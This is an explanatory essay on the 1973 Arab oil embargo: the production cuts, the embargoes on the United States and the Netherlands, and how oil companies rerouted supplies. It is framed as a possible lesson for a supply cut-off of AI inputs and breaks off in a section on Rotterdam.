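# The 1973 Arab oil embargo, the importers' responses, and what they suggest for a cut-off of AI inputs

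## Supply chokepoints and the oil trade before October 1973

In the 1973 oil embargo, Arab producers banned oil shipments to the United States and a few other countries during a war between Israel and its neighbours. The producers also cut their total output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Importing countries then built up emergency stocks, agreed on rules for sharing oil, used less of it and looked for new suppliers.

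Those responses may interest governments that want to know whether they could withstand a different kind of cut-off. Suppose states sign an agreement limiting AI development, one country breaks it, and the others penalise that country. If it controls something they need, such as a refined mineral or a machine for making chips, it can retaliate by refusing to sell.

The usual comparison is 1973, because a group of small states then used their hold on one commodity against much stronger states. McFarland (2012), a historian's review of the US government's published papers on the crisis, describes how disconcerted American officials were that recently colonised countries could coerce a superpower. The importers' defences have also been in use for half a century, so they can be judged on their record.

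### Basic terms

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain, or a place on a trade route, that buyers cannot quickly go around. A chokepoint holder is a state, or a group of states acting together, that can close one. The Suez Canal was a chokepoint for Europe's oil. About 1.5 million barrels a day passed through it before forty sunken ships blocked it during the war of 1956, according to the economist James Hamilton. It closed again in June 1967. Tankers could still sail around Africa, but the round trip from the Persian Gulf to Europe then took 68 days instead of 22 to 24, according to a briefing that month recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Briefing by Director of Central Intelligence McCone* (1967). A tanker that takes three times as long per voyage delivers a third as much oil a year, and there were too few spare tankers to make up the difference.

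A good is fungible when one seller's unit can replace another's. Crude oil is nearly fungible. Grades differ, and a refinery handles some better than others, but one that loses its Saudi supply can often run on Iranian or Nigerian oil. A destination embargo bans sales to named countries, while a production cut lowers supply to every buyer. If the good is fungible, a destination embargo may do little more than change who buys from whom. A French official told American diplomats in June 1967 that importers could rearrange supplies among themselves if some countries could go on buying Middle Eastern oil, according to a telegram printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

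Spare capacity is output that a producer could add quickly but normally holds back. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the world lost the oil of two countries that had produced nearly 9 percent of world supply. Saudi Arabia had kept a large amount of capacity idle through the 1980s. Hamilton writes that it used this capacity to restore world output to its earlier level by November.

If no spare capacity exists, the price has to rise until buyers want no more than there is. How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each one percent change in price:

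elasticity = (% change in quantity) ÷ (% change in price)

If the elasticity is −0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 10 percent price rise reduces consumption by 1 percent, so prices must rise by about 50 percent to absorb a 5 percent shortage. With an elasticity of −0.5, a rise of about 10 percent would be enough. Demand for oil is usually much less elastic in the short run (weeks or months) than in the long run (years), because people cannot replace their cars and furnaces quickly. Some users can switch faster than others. *Fighting the Last War* (Lynch, 1986) found that most of the fall in American oil use in the first year of the 1979 crisis came from electric utilities, which had been burning only 12 percent of the country's oil. Long-run adjustment can be very large. World consumption fell so much in the early 1980s that Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production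 and still could not hold the price up.

The last distinction is between a stock, a quantity on hand at one moment, and a flow, a quantity per day. McCone put Western Europe's oil reserves at the end of June 1967 at 30 to 40 days' supply. He estimated the shortfall at between 0.5 and 1.5 million barrels a day, against demand of 10 million. At that level of demand, 35 days' supply is 350 million barrels, which would cover a shortfall of 1.5 million barrels a day for about 230 days if companies could use every barrel. They cannot, because pipelines and refineries need some oil in them to work. A stock can cover a shortfall temporarily, but a lasting shortfall ends only when supply recovers or consumption falls.

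### The oil trade in the early 1970s

By 1973 the Middle East produced 42 percent of the crude oil outside the Communist countries and held 63 percent of the reserves, according to the National Petroleum Council's *Emergency Preparedness for Interruption of Petroleum Imports into the United States* (1973). The Council was a group of oil executives that advised the US Department of the Interior. US output peaked in 1970 at just over 9 million barrels a day, but demand was by then approaching 15 million, according to CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* (2013). Western Europe and Japan had little oil of their own and depended far more heavily on the Middle East than the United States did. European economies ran mainly on coal until the 1950s, then switched to oil within about fifteen years.

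Seven Western companies, five of them American, dominated the trade between these producers and consumers and were known in the industry as the Seven Sisters. They pumped the oil under long-term concessions from the producing governments, carried much of it in tankers they owned or chartered, refined it in their own plants and sold the products. Four of them jointly owned Aramco, which produced Saudi Arabia's oil. Control of shipping and refining gave the companies power over governments as well as customers, because a government that seized its oilfields might be unable to sell the oil. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, a boycott took its oil off the world market. By 1967 McCone thought the companies' power was weakening. European governments were quietly offering to help Arab states run any fields they seized, and he expected transport to be the main remaining difficulty.

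The producing governments drew their income from a share of the oil companies' profits, which the companies calculated from an official posted price rather than the sale price. Through the 1960s the posted price stayed at $1.80 a barrel, while buyers paid $1.30 to $1.50 and governments received about 99 cents. Raising the posted price therefore increased the companies' tax even if the sale price stayed the same.

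Until 1970 the oil companies set the posted price. Then Libya, under its new leader Muammar Gaddafi, forced them to raise it and to increase the government's share of profits from 50 to 55 percent. Libya was in a strong position because the Suez Canal was still shut, the pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean had broken in Syria, and Libyan oil had only a short voyage to Europe. Other governments wanted the same terms. In the Tehran agreement of February 1971 the companies accepted a 55 percent tax rate for the Gulf producers, an immediate rise in the posted price and further rises on a fixed schedule. A similar agreement for oil shipped from the Mediterranean followed at Tripoli in April. Washington urged the companies to be flexible because, McFarland explains, officials feared nationalisation if the companies refused, and the United States still imported little enough for most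 of the cost to fall on Europe and Japan. By June 1973 the Gulf posted price was about $2.90 a barrel, and governments were receiving $1.70.

Two organisations with similar names represented oil producers. Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iran and Iraq founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, after the oil companies had cut the posted price. OPEC dealt with prices and taxes, and by 1973 it also included Nigeria and Indonesia. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya set up the smaller, all-Arab Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC) in January 1968. They meant it to be moderate and restricted membership to states that lived mainly from oil, which kept out Egypt, Syria and Algeria. They later relaxed this rule. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, compared OAPEC to the European Economic Community. In October 1973 OPEC's Gulf members, including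 Iran, raised prices, while Arab ministers alone cut production and imposed the embargo.

### The embargo of 1967

OAPEC's founders had in mind the recent failure of an Arab oil embargo. On 4 and 5 June 1967, as the Six-Day War began, Arab oil ministers met in Baghdad and resolved to deny oil to any country that took part in aggression against an Arab state. On 6 June Radio Cairo accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attacks. The United States denied it, but within days Iraq, Kuwait, Algeria and Bahrain had banned exports to the United States and Britain. Producers also banned exports to West Germany. Libya stopped all production, which surprised its petroleum minister, who had returned from Baghdad expecting a ban only on countries that helped Israel.

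American officials had prepared for a worse disruption. At a meeting on 23 May, they put total Arab output at 9.6 million barrels a day and estimated how much of it other producers could replace.

| Source of replacement oil | At once (million barrels a day) | Within six months (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.0 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Iran | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 0.35–0.5 |
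| Indonesia | 0.1 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Total | 1.6 | 3.8–4.6 |

Even after six months, replacements would have covered less than half of the oil lost in a complete Arab stoppage. The embargo was never that severe for long, partly because several of the governments behind it did not want it to work. Kuwait's ruler told the American ambassador that he hoped the cut-off would be brief, and proposed falsifying tankers' papers so that they could carry Kuwaiti oil to Britain or the United States. The British Foreign Office rejected the idea for reasons of prudence rather than ethics. Later telegrams in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* report more breaches of the embargo. By August, Libya was encouraging companies to ship oil to the embargoed countries through Canada and Ireland, Abu Dhabi was selling to Britain, and Bahrain was supplying both Britain and the United States.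 West German officials had stopped asking which country the oil in their pipelines came from.

The embargo also cost the exporters money while their competitors gained. Iran and Venezuela refused to join, and an Iranian diplomat admitted that his government was pleased with the extra sales. In Libya, ministers and union leaders wanted the revenue back. Arab heads of state ended the embargo at Khartoum on 1 September, after less than three months. As part of the settlement, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Libya agreed to pay Egypt and Jordan a total of $378 million a year.

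Many people at the time credited American spare capacity with the embargo's failure. In the National Petroleum Council's *US Petroleum Imports* (1969), oil executives argued that the embargo had failed mainly because the United States could supply itself and still export crude to Europe. They had a reason to stress this, since they were defending import quotas that protected American producers, but British officials also praised the speed of the American response. Lynch's figures suggest a smaller role. Texas had a stated capacity of 5.25 million barrels a day in 1967, about twice what it was producing that May. When the embargo removed about 5 million barrels a day from the market, the state's regulators raised permitted output from 3.2 to 4.2 million, but production peaked at 3.6 million in August. Analysts later concluded that producers could have brought into use only about 1 million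 of the roughly 4 million barrels a day of surplus American capacity on paper, and that doing so would have taken 90 days. Some companies had built only enough pipelines and pumps for the output that regulators normally allowed.

American oil helped, but Texas was producing only about 1 million barrels a day more in August than in May, too little to replace 5 million. The leaks and the early return of Arab exports to countries outside the ban probably did more. If the producers had kept their total output down, neither would have been enough, and spare capacity elsewhere would have mattered far more.

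### What had changed by 1973

By then the United States had no spare capacity left. For decades the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's oil industry, had forecast demand each month and limited production to match. This held the price steady and kept some capacity in reserve. The commission kept raising the limits as demand grew in the late 1960s, and on 16 March 1972 it set the following month's limit at 100 percent (Texas Observer, 2008). Production from the ageing Texas fields declined anyway. The National Petroleum Council reported in November 1973 that the country could have replaced all its imports until 1967, but now had no spare capacity.

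Imports had grown much faster than the industry expected. In 1970 the United States used 14.9 million barrels a day and imported about 3.4 million of them, or 23 percent. In 1973 it was on course to use 17.7 million, with over 35 percent from abroad. The Council's 1969 report had cited a forecast that imports, excluding heavy fuel oil, would rise from about 14 percent of supply to about 24 percent by 1985 if the quotas stayed in place. Domestic oil output then stagnated, natural gas production declined, nuclear plants opened late and pollution rules discouraged coal. Foreign supplies, chiefly from the Middle East, met all of the growth in American oil demand after 1970. President Nixon ended the quotas in April 1973.

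The world market had tightened too. In 1969 Saudi and Iranian leaders were offering the United States long-term supplies at a discount, but Washington refused them to protect domestic producers. Within about a year, growing demand in America, Europe and Japan was straining supply. American refiners could no longer raise output enough to meet the winter peak of 1972–73, and by June more than a thousand filling stations had closed for lack of petrol. The price controls Nixon introduced in 1971 made the shortages worse. On 26 October 1973 American stocks of petrol, heating oil and heavy fuel oil were 71 million barrels below normal, and crude stocks were 14 million below. The embargo could not have caused these shortfalls, because tankers took about a month to reach the United States from the Gulf and the last cargoes loaded before the ban were still arriving.

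Many officials in Washington had believed for at least two years that another Arab–Israeli war would disrupt oil supplies. From early 1973, Yamani and other Saudi leaders warned them repeatedly, in private and in the *Washington Post*, that the United States could lose its access to Arab oil because of its support for Israel.

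## The Arab production cuts and embargo of 1973 to 1974

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. The attack surprised the American government, although officials had foreseen that a new war would threaten oil supplies. On 12 October President Nixon authorised an airlift of arms to Israel, while the Soviet Union was resupplying Egypt and Syria. Over the next eight days oil producers raised prices, cut production and banned sales to particular countries. People often refer to these three separate steps together as "the embargo".

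### The price increase and the first production cuts

For months OPEC's Gulf members, including Iran, had been negotiating with the oil companies over prices and taxes. In October they demanded that the companies double the posted price to $6.02 a barrel. On 16 October, while the companies were still preparing a counter-offer, the governments announced a price of $5.12, an increase of 70 percent, and told the companies to take it or leave it, according to the CIA's *International Oil Developments*, an intelligence bulletin from December 1973. The governments also set future posted prices at 140 percent of the market price, which implied a market price of about $3.65. They attached no political conditions to the increase and set no end date. A much larger increase followed in December.

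The next day Arab oil ministers, meeting in Kuwait, agreed to cut production. *Oil and Security* (1974), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reprints their resolution. Each country would immediately cut its output by at least 5 percent from the September level, and then each month by at least 5 percent from the previous month's level. Six cuts of 5 percent would have removed about 26 percent of production, and twelve about 46 percent. The ministers meant to continue until "the international community compels Israel to relinquish our occupied territories", or until a country's own economy could not bear further cuts, which gave any government that needed the money a reason to stop.

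That evening the White House's *Evening Notes* (1973), a summary for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, reported the cuts and the demands behind them, which were Israeli withdrawal and the restoration of Palestinian refugees' rights.

### The embargo on the United States and the Netherlands

In the Kuwait resolution, the ministers recommended that each state cut supplies to the United States most severely and work towards halting them completely, but they did not require any state to stop selling to a particular country. Saudi Arabia did much to keep this a recommendation, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005). The Saudis supported production cuts but not an embargo, and hoped that Washington would take the wording as a warning.

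On 19 October Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel. The political scientist Licklider writes in *The Power of Oil* (1988) that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a large sum partly to gain credit with Israel before pressing it for concessions in peace talks. They assumed that Arab governments were already so angry that an aid bill would make no difference, but they misjudged Saudi Arabia. McFarland notes that the American ambassador there, James Akins, reported on 23 October that King Faisal had decided on an embargo only after learning of the request. On 16 October the CIA's director, William Colby, had dismissed Saudi talk of a cut-off, arguing that Faisal was emotional but usually calmed down.

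Accounts of the next few days differ slightly. The Oil & Gas Journal dates the Kuwaiti and Emirati bans to 18 October and the Saudi ban to the 19th. The Center for Israel Education's *October 17, 1973* puts Libya first, on 19 October, and the other exporters a day later. If Kuwait and the Emirates did act on the 18th, the aid request cannot have caused their bans. It does seem to have been decisive for the Saudi ban, which mattered most because Saudi Arabia produced more than 40 percent of Arab oil.

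By 24 October every Arab producer had banned oil exports to the United States, and Algeria, Iraq and Kuwait had also banned exports to the Netherlands, according to the CIA's *The Current State of the Arab Oil Embargo* (1973). Most of the other producers soon stopped exports to the Netherlands too, and the embargo was later extended to Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia.

On 9 October the Dutch government had condemned the attack on Israel, which no other member of the European Community had done. The prime minister and other ministers had also attended rallies in support of Israel. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, the Netherlands supplied Israel with oil during the war and let the United States use bases on Dutch soil for the airlift, but Licklider writes that every Community member refused the use of bases for it.

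In 1967 embargoed oil had gone to other buyers. This time Saudi Arabia and Kuwait added to their general production cut by not producing the oil they would have sold to the embargoed countries, so that nobody could buy it and pass it on. On 24 October the CIA estimated how much this would reduce Saudi output by the end of November.

| Reason for the Saudi reduction | Thousand barrels a day |
|---|---|
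| General cut of 10 percent | 820 |
| Oil that had been going to the United States, directly or as products refined elsewhere | 800 |
| Planned growth that Aramco had to give up | 700 |
| Total | 2,320 |

The total cut was about a quarter of the 8.9 million barrels a day that Aramco had planned to produce by then. The ban on shipments to the United States accounted for a third of the cut.

### Friendly, neutral and hostile countries

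The producers sorted their customers into three groups according to their position on Israel.

| Group | Main members in November 1973 | Arab oil allowed under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | France, Spain, Britain, and Muslim countries in Africa and Asia | Average imports of January to September 1973 |
| Neutral | West Germany, Italy, Japan | Whatever remained after the friendly countries had their share |
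| Hostile | United States, Netherlands | None |

Even friendly countries could not get the extra oil they would normally have bought as their consumption grew. In December the ministers promised to supply African, Muslim and friendly countries with all the oil those countries had under contract, provided that none of it reached an embargoed country.

Neutral countries bore the whole of each further production cut, because hostile countries were already receiving no Arab oil and friendly countries were exempt from the cuts. In December the CIA calculated that another 5 percent cut in production would reduce the neutral countries' Arab oil by about 8 percent.

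Each producer kept its own list, and no central office ran the system. The first Saudi list named seven friendly countries, including Britain "for the moment". CIA analysts expected Libya to exempt France and Italy but not Britain. By mid-December Saudi Arabia had added Taiwan to its list, and Abu Dhabi had added Japan and West Germany. Licklider reports that Canada's government could not find out for at least a month whether it was under embargo. Canada was under embargo until December, when the producers reclassified it as neutral.

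A country's classification only partly determined how much oil it received. West Germany was neutral, but about 35 percent of its oil came through the Dutch port of Rotterdam. Oil companies also rerouted cargoes on a large scale, which spread the losses very differently than the producers had planned.

Arab governments expected the classification to divide the importers. The CIA reported on 24 October that they recognised the United States "can be discomforted but not seriously hurt". They hoped that more vulnerable countries such as Japan and Italy would give in quickly, and that Europe and Japan would then put pressure on Washington. France had good reason to stay out of any common front, because it might lose its own Arab oil if it shared any with its neighbours.

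This part of the plan worked. The Netherlands' European partners refused its request to share oil. Britain would not send the Netherlands oil from any source, and it opposed the companies' efforts to ship non-Arab oil to embargoed countries. President Pompidou of France told Kissinger that his country could not endure years of worry while it waited for Arab governments to see reason.

### Divisions among the producers

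Iraq refused to join the production cuts. At the meeting in Kuwait, its delegates wanted the Arab states to nationalise Western oil companies' assets, impose a strict embargo on Israel's supporters, break off diplomatic relations with them and withdraw Arab money from their banks. They argued that a general 5 percent cut would punish friends as well as enemies. The Gulf states thought this programme too extreme, and the Iraqis walked out. OAPEC could act only by consensus, so the remaining ministers met again as the Conference of Arab Oil Ministers.

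Iraq carried out part of its programme alone. It nationalised the American and Dutch shares in Basrah Petroleum, the last foreign company producing oil in the country, and banned exports to the United States and the Netherlands. The ban affected only 50,000 barrels a day, 3 percent of Iraq's exports, and all other customers still received their full supply. In October the CIA had expected Iraqi output to fall to 1.4 million barrels a day by November. November output was about 2 million, down from 2.2 million in September because of war damage to an export terminal in Syria.

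Iraq's need for revenue explains much of this. Its oil revenue had fallen in 1972, when it nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company and then had trouble selling the oil. It planned to raise output to 3.5 million barrels a day by the end of 1975 to pay for development. According to the CIA, Iraq's leaders also believed that the cuts would make more enemies than friends for the Arab cause.

Libya and Algeria also talked more radically than they acted. A second CIA report, *The Current State of the Arab Oil Embargo* (1973), dated 5 November, described Libya as interpreting its 5 percent cut loosely and enforcing the embargo laxly. Algerian output had fallen, but apparently because of technical problems in the oilfields. Abu Dhabi enforced the embargo without cutting production at all. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which supplied 60 percent of Arab oil exports, made most of the cuts, although they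 were the two governments most anxious to stay on good terms with Washington.

### From the November cuts to the end of the embargo

On 4 and 5 November the ministers agreed that each participating country would produce 25 percent less than in September, counting the oil it withheld under the embargoes, and that another 5 percent cut would follow in December. The previous agreed cut was 5 percent, but the CIA estimated that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had already cut production by 25 percent. Its analysts thought Faisal wanted to commit the other producers to matching him. The Oil & Gas Journal puts the earlier Saudi and Kuwaiti cuts at 30 percent. If that is right, the new rule allowed both countries to raise production.

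By then, Arab exports had fallen from 19.5 million barrels a day in mid-October to about 15 million. The CIA expected the following losses by the end of November.

| Importer | Loss of Arab oil (million barrels a day) | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1 | 12% |
| Western Europe | 1.4 | 8% |
| Japan | 0.5 | 9% |

CSIS estimates the overall loss at roughly 4 million barrels a day, or 7 percent of pre-embargo consumption, after allowing for leaks in the embargo and extra production elsewhere.

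The producers soon began to reward political statements. On 6 November the European Community's foreign ministers issued a declaration on the Middle East that pleased Arab governments. On 18 November the oil ministers suspended the December cut for every Community member except the Netherlands. They did not exempt Japan, which caused near-panic in Tokyo.

At their meeting on 8 December the ministers announced that the monthly cuts would resume in January, which surprised observers who had expected them to relent. But they also softened their political terms. In October they had demanded Israeli withdrawal itself. Now they offered to lift the American embargo as soon as Israel began to carry out a signed withdrawal timetable guaranteed by the United States, and to restore production in stages as Israel withdrew.

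Less than three weeks later they gave up the January cut as well. On 24 and 25 December they raised output from 75 to 85 percent of the September level, gave Japan special treatment, and restored Belgium's full supply. In their communiqué they explained that they did not want to cause any country's economic collapse. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, as prices soared in early 1974 Saudi leaders also feared that very expensive oil would strengthen the Communist bloc, provoke economic or military retaliation, encourage the development of substitutes, and tempt other producers to cheat.

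By January 1974 the Saudis were willing to break their own embargo in secret. Akins (1974), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*, reported that the government had decided to resume fuel deliveries to the US Navy's Sixth and Seventh Fleets. Yamani, the oil minister, said the only Saudis who knew were himself, his deputy Prince Saud, and the king. They wanted the transfers made outside the country so that Saudi records would not show them. The plan collapsed when Frank Jungers, the president of Aramco, told Yamani's staff about it. They had heard of no such order, and when one of them flew to Europe to ask Yamani, he denied giving it. Akins told Yamani that the fleets hardly mattered because the whole embargo would end the next day, but Yamani said it would not.

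On 18 January 1974 Israel agreed with Egypt to pull its forces back from the Suez Canal, and it completed the withdrawal in early March. The Arab ministers then met in Tripoli and Vienna and lifted the embargo on the United States on 18 March, subject to a review in June. Syria and Libya refused to endorse the decision, and Algeria accepted it only until 1 June. The ministers also reclassified Italy and West Germany as friendly. The ban on the Netherlands continued until 11 July.

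### Whether the embargo achieved its political aims

The producers did not get what they had demanded in October. When they lifted the American embargo, Israel had withdrawn from a strip of land along the Suez Canal but still held most of the territory it had taken in 1967, including Jerusalem. No one had settled the status of the Palestinians. By March the ministers were describing a more modest aim, "to draw the attention of the world to the Arab cause", and saying they had achieved it. They pointed to statements by the European Community and Japan, and to signs of a change in American policy.

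Many scholars agreed with them, at least about Europe and Japan. Licklider, who argues the opposite, quotes several. Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that the cuts had an enormous impact on West European policy. Klaus Knorr later listed the episode among four successful cases of economic coercion, although he doubted that the embargo itself had contributed much.

Licklider compared five countries' policies towards the Arab–Israeli conflict between 1967 and 1982, using published sources and interviews with officials and others. He chose Canada as the industrial country least dependent on Middle Eastern oil, Japan as the most dependent, the Netherlands as an embargoed country and Britain as one the Arab producers classed as friendly. He included the United States because only it could influence Israel on questions as important as those in the conflict. He found that the cuts had little or no effect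 on any of the five countries' policies.

#### The European declaration

In their declaration of 6 November, the nine Community governments called on Israel to end the territorial occupation it had maintained since 1967 and said that a peace settlement must take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights. The Dutch signed, although days earlier one of their junior ministers had told American diplomats that the Netherlands would not change its policy even if it had to go without oil. The American government and the Dutch public thought that the Arabs had forced the change.

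Licklider thinks the Dutch would almost certainly have signed the declaration anyway. In 1972 their foreign minister had recommended nearly the same position, and they had voted for a similar resolution at the United Nations. The declaration was also vague. The governments did not define the Palestinians' rights or say whether Israel should leave all the occupied land or only part of it. The question of how much land Israel should leave was also the main ambiguity in Security Council Resolution 242, the 1967 text on which most countries based their policy. Signing did not end the embargo on the Netherlands, but Licklider found no evidence that the Dutch then offered anything more.

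#### Japan

Japan issued a statement much like the European one on the same day. The next day Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared Japan unfriendly. The Arab governments apparently wanted it to end all diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, give the Arabs military aid and pressure the United States. On 22 November, four days after the ministers had excluded it from the European exemption, Japan went further than Europe. It called for Israel to withdraw from all the territory taken in 1967, endorsed Palestinian self-determination and threatened to reconsider its policy towards Israel. Senior Japanese politicians then toured the Middle East promising aid, which some estimates put at up to $3.3 billion. On 25 December the producers reclassified Japan as friendly.

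That sequence is hard to explain without the oil cuts, and Licklider lists Japan's threat among the decisions they seem to have shaped. But he argues that the concession was small. Japan had been one of the most pro-Arab industrial countries before the war. The producers rewarded it for a statement and a set of promises, but it met none of the four demands, never carried out its threat and failed to deliver much of the promised aid.

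#### Military bases and arms

Licklider thought only one change might have been more than rhetoric, which was European governments' refusal to let the United States use their bases for the airlift. Britain also stopped selling arms to both sides, which mattered because about half of Israel's tanks were British. A similar British ban in 1967 had lasted one day, but this one lasted until the Egyptian–Israeli agreement in January 1974.

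Both measures had practical consequences, so they are better evidence of Arab influence than the declarations are. Their timing complicates the argument, though, because Nixon authorised the airlift five days before the first production cut, and Britain imposed its arms ban as soon as war broke out. If oil influenced those early decisions, it was because governments feared a future embargo.

#### American diplomacy

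The United States had not been pressing Israel for concessions before the war. By early 1974 Kissinger was flying between Middle Eastern capitals to arrange Israeli withdrawals. He had first threatened to do nothing for a peace settlement until the producers lifted the embargo, but the administration gradually became more accommodating, McFarland writes. It negotiated with Saudi Arabia over the wording of Nixon's State of the Union address, in which Nixon promised that the agreement with Egypt was only a "first step" towards carrying out Resolution 242.

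Licklider argues that American policy would probably have been much the same without the embargo. The administration had long favoured a negotiated settlement that excluded the Soviet Union and the radical Arab states. Kissinger worried more about a confrontation with the Soviet Union than about oil, and he kept the officials and interest groups most concerned with oil out of the decisions. The war alone also gave Washington strong reasons to act. The Saudi role in Nixon's speech shows that the embargo influenced what American leaders said. The embargo may also have made them move faster, but there is less evidence that it changed their goals. The producers lifted the embargo two months before Kissinger secured an Israeli withdrawal agreement with Syria.

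#### Why the concessions were small

Licklider compared the Arab states' demands with the results by ranking the ways a government can turn against another country. From weakest to strongest, these are verbal disagreement, better relations with that country's enemies, symbolic gestures, economic coercion and military force. The Arab states asked other governments to compel Israel to give up land, which meant economic or military coercion, but they received mainly statements and friendlier relations.

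He explains this by domestic politics in the importing countries. No government lost office because of the shortage, and no major party in the five countries attacked its leaders for failing to deal with the crisis. Business groups lobbied for more pro-Arab policies with little success. In the polls he examined from Canada, Britain and the United States, attitudes towards Israel hardly changed. He also notes that public threats can turn a dispute into a question of national independence, which makes it harder for leaders to give way.

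The officials he interviewed may have understated the pressure, because they had an obvious reason to deny being coerced. He also counts only policy towards the Arab–Israeli conflict, so Britain's refusal to send oil to the Netherlands does not affect his verdict, although he recognises that the cuts caused it.

Resources for the Future's *Forty Years Later* reaches a similar conclusion, calling the embargo a token gesture because companies rerouted enough oil to spare its intended targets a major disruption. That description fits the bans on particular countries, but the production cuts reduced the total supply, and Japan changed its position under the threat of further cuts.

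All five countries did move towards the Arab position after 1974, at least in what they said. According to *Political Power and the Arab Oil Weapon*, Pipes's review of Licklider's book, Licklider thought industrial countries did this more because they wanted to sell to newly rich Arab states than because they feared another cut-off. Almost none of the Dutch, Canadian and American officials and observers he interviewed mentioned future oil supplies as a reason for the change, although supply remained a concern in Britain and Japan. The embargo contributed indirectly, because the production cuts had helped to drive up the oil price. Exporters normally lose money when they refuse to sell, but in 1973 and 1974 the Arab producers became much richer while selling less oil. Licklider thought this was unlikely to happen again.

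## How oil companies rerouted supplies to the embargoed countries

The Arab producers relied on Western oil companies to carry out their embargo. The companies shipped most of the oil and decided which refinery received each cargo. An Arab government could forbid a company to deliver its oil to Rotterdam or New York, and could take away the company's concession if it disobeyed. But it could not control where the company sent oil from Iran, Nigeria or Venezuela.

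The companies had not wanted to choose who went short. In *The Reckoning*, a chapter of his history of the Seven Sisters, Sampson writes that some companies had told governments before the crisis that allocating oil was a government's job. The governments had discussed it but could not agree on a formula, so the companies had to allocate the oil themselves when the cuts began.

### How the rerouting worked

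Each large company already bought oil in several countries and sold it in many more. Exxon, for instance, had 500 tankers moving between 65 countries and planned their voyages with a computer system that linked New York, Houston and Tokyo. In October 1973 its staff worked nights and weekends to replan the voyages.

Oil companies first stopped delivering Arab oil to the embargoed countries, to show the producers they had obeyed. They then sent those countries non-Arab oil meant for other customers, and gave those customers Arab oil instead. Finally, they adjusted the quantities so that every country lost roughly the same percentage of its supply. Shell, which called this "equal misery", trebled its deliveries of Nigerian oil to the Netherlands and doubled its deliveries of Iranian oil. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004), a history that draws on Dutch government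 archives, reports that the extra oil had previously gone to Britain.

Some Arab oil probably reached the embargoed countries too. Libya's national oil company kept filling tankers bound for the United States as long as their papers did not name an American port. An Algerian official told one captain that his government had no interest in what tankers did on the open sea. Kuwait's oil minister suggested at a press conference that he would not object to discreet evasion. A Dutch envoy who toured the Gulf in late October advised his government to reveal as little as possible, because publicity might provoke the producers into new measures. Dutch officials became much more guarded about their import figures in November, which is one reason the true losses are still hard to establish. Shell's chief executive, Gerrit Wagner, later maintained that Shell had observed the embargo throughout. Hellema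 and colleagues consider it an open question whether embargoed oil also reached Rotterdam.

### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B each use 100 units of oil a day. One group of producers supplies 100 units and is about to ban sales to A. All other producers supply the other 100. At first, each country buys half its oil from each group. In each sum below, the first number is oil from the embargoing producers and the second is oil from the others.

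| Situation | Country A (embargoed) | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the embargo | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Ban, no rerouting | 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Ban, with rerouting | 0 + 100 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Ban and a production cut of 20, with rerouting | 0 + 90 = 90 | 80 + 10 = 90 |

Without rerouting, country A loses half its oil and the embargoing producers have 50 units they cannot sell. Rerouting prevents the shortage, although some voyages may be longer. If the producers also cut their output by 20 units, total supply falls from 200 to 180 and each country loses 10 percent of its oil, the same loss as if the producers had cut output without banning anyone.

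Saudi Arabia and Kuwait went further and left the embargoed oil in the ground. In the example, the producers would stop pumping the 50 units that A used to buy. Total supply would fall to 150, and the companies would give each country 75. B would suffer as much as A, although the producers had meant to spare B.

Rerouting has a limit because A can buy only from the other producers. If they had only 60 units to sell, A could get at most 60, however willing the companies were to help.

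### Pressure from Britain and France

The Arab producers classed Britain as friendly, but oil companies were diverting Iranian and Nigerian oil from Britain to the embargoed Netherlands. On 21 October the prime minister, Edward Heath, who also faced a coal miners' strike, summoned Frank McFadzean of Shell and Eric Drake of BP to Chequers, his official country house. He insisted that they keep up full deliveries to Britain.

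Both men refused. McFadzean remarked that Royal Dutch Shell was 60 percent Dutch. Heath then turned to Drake, because the British government owned about half of BP. Drake, who had taken legal advice, replied that he would obey only a written instruction naming the countries that would receive less oil. Heath said he could not put it in writing. He had threatened to compel the companies with an Order in Council, which ministers can issue without a vote in Parliament, but he never issued one. A written order would have made his government openly responsible for taking oil from a European Community partner in Britain's first year as a member.

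Wagner said that the French government put similar pressure on the companies. In November there were rumours that it would use the law to make them deliver everything they had contracted to supply.

The companies refused mainly to protect themselves. They told Heath that they risked losing their property abroad if they did not treat foreign customers fairly. Shell's head of government relations, Geoffrey Chandler, told the BBC on 5 December that any other course would be "suicide" for an international group. If Shell had given in to Heath, it would also have had no good reason to refuse the same demand from the Dutch or the French.

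The *Evening Standard* in London complained that "The Dutch are getting British oil". Lord Carrington, the new energy minister, and his advisers kept arguing with Shell. In private, British officials seemed more willing to tolerate the arrangement. Shortly before a European summit in December, one of them told the Dutch ambassador that an "invisible hand" was already looking after the Netherlands. He saw no point in a public sharing scheme, which he thought would only restrict the companies without producing more oil.

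### The Netherlands

#### Rotterdam

Most of the oil that reached the Netherlands went on to other countries. In 1972 about 130 million tonnes of crude arrived there. The Dutch sent 59 million tonnes directly abroad and refined the other 71 million, then exported some 50 million tonnes of oil products. Refineries around Rotterdam had about a tenth of Europe's refining capacity. Antwerp's refineries depended entirely on a pipeline from Rotterdam that carried some 25 million tonnes a year.

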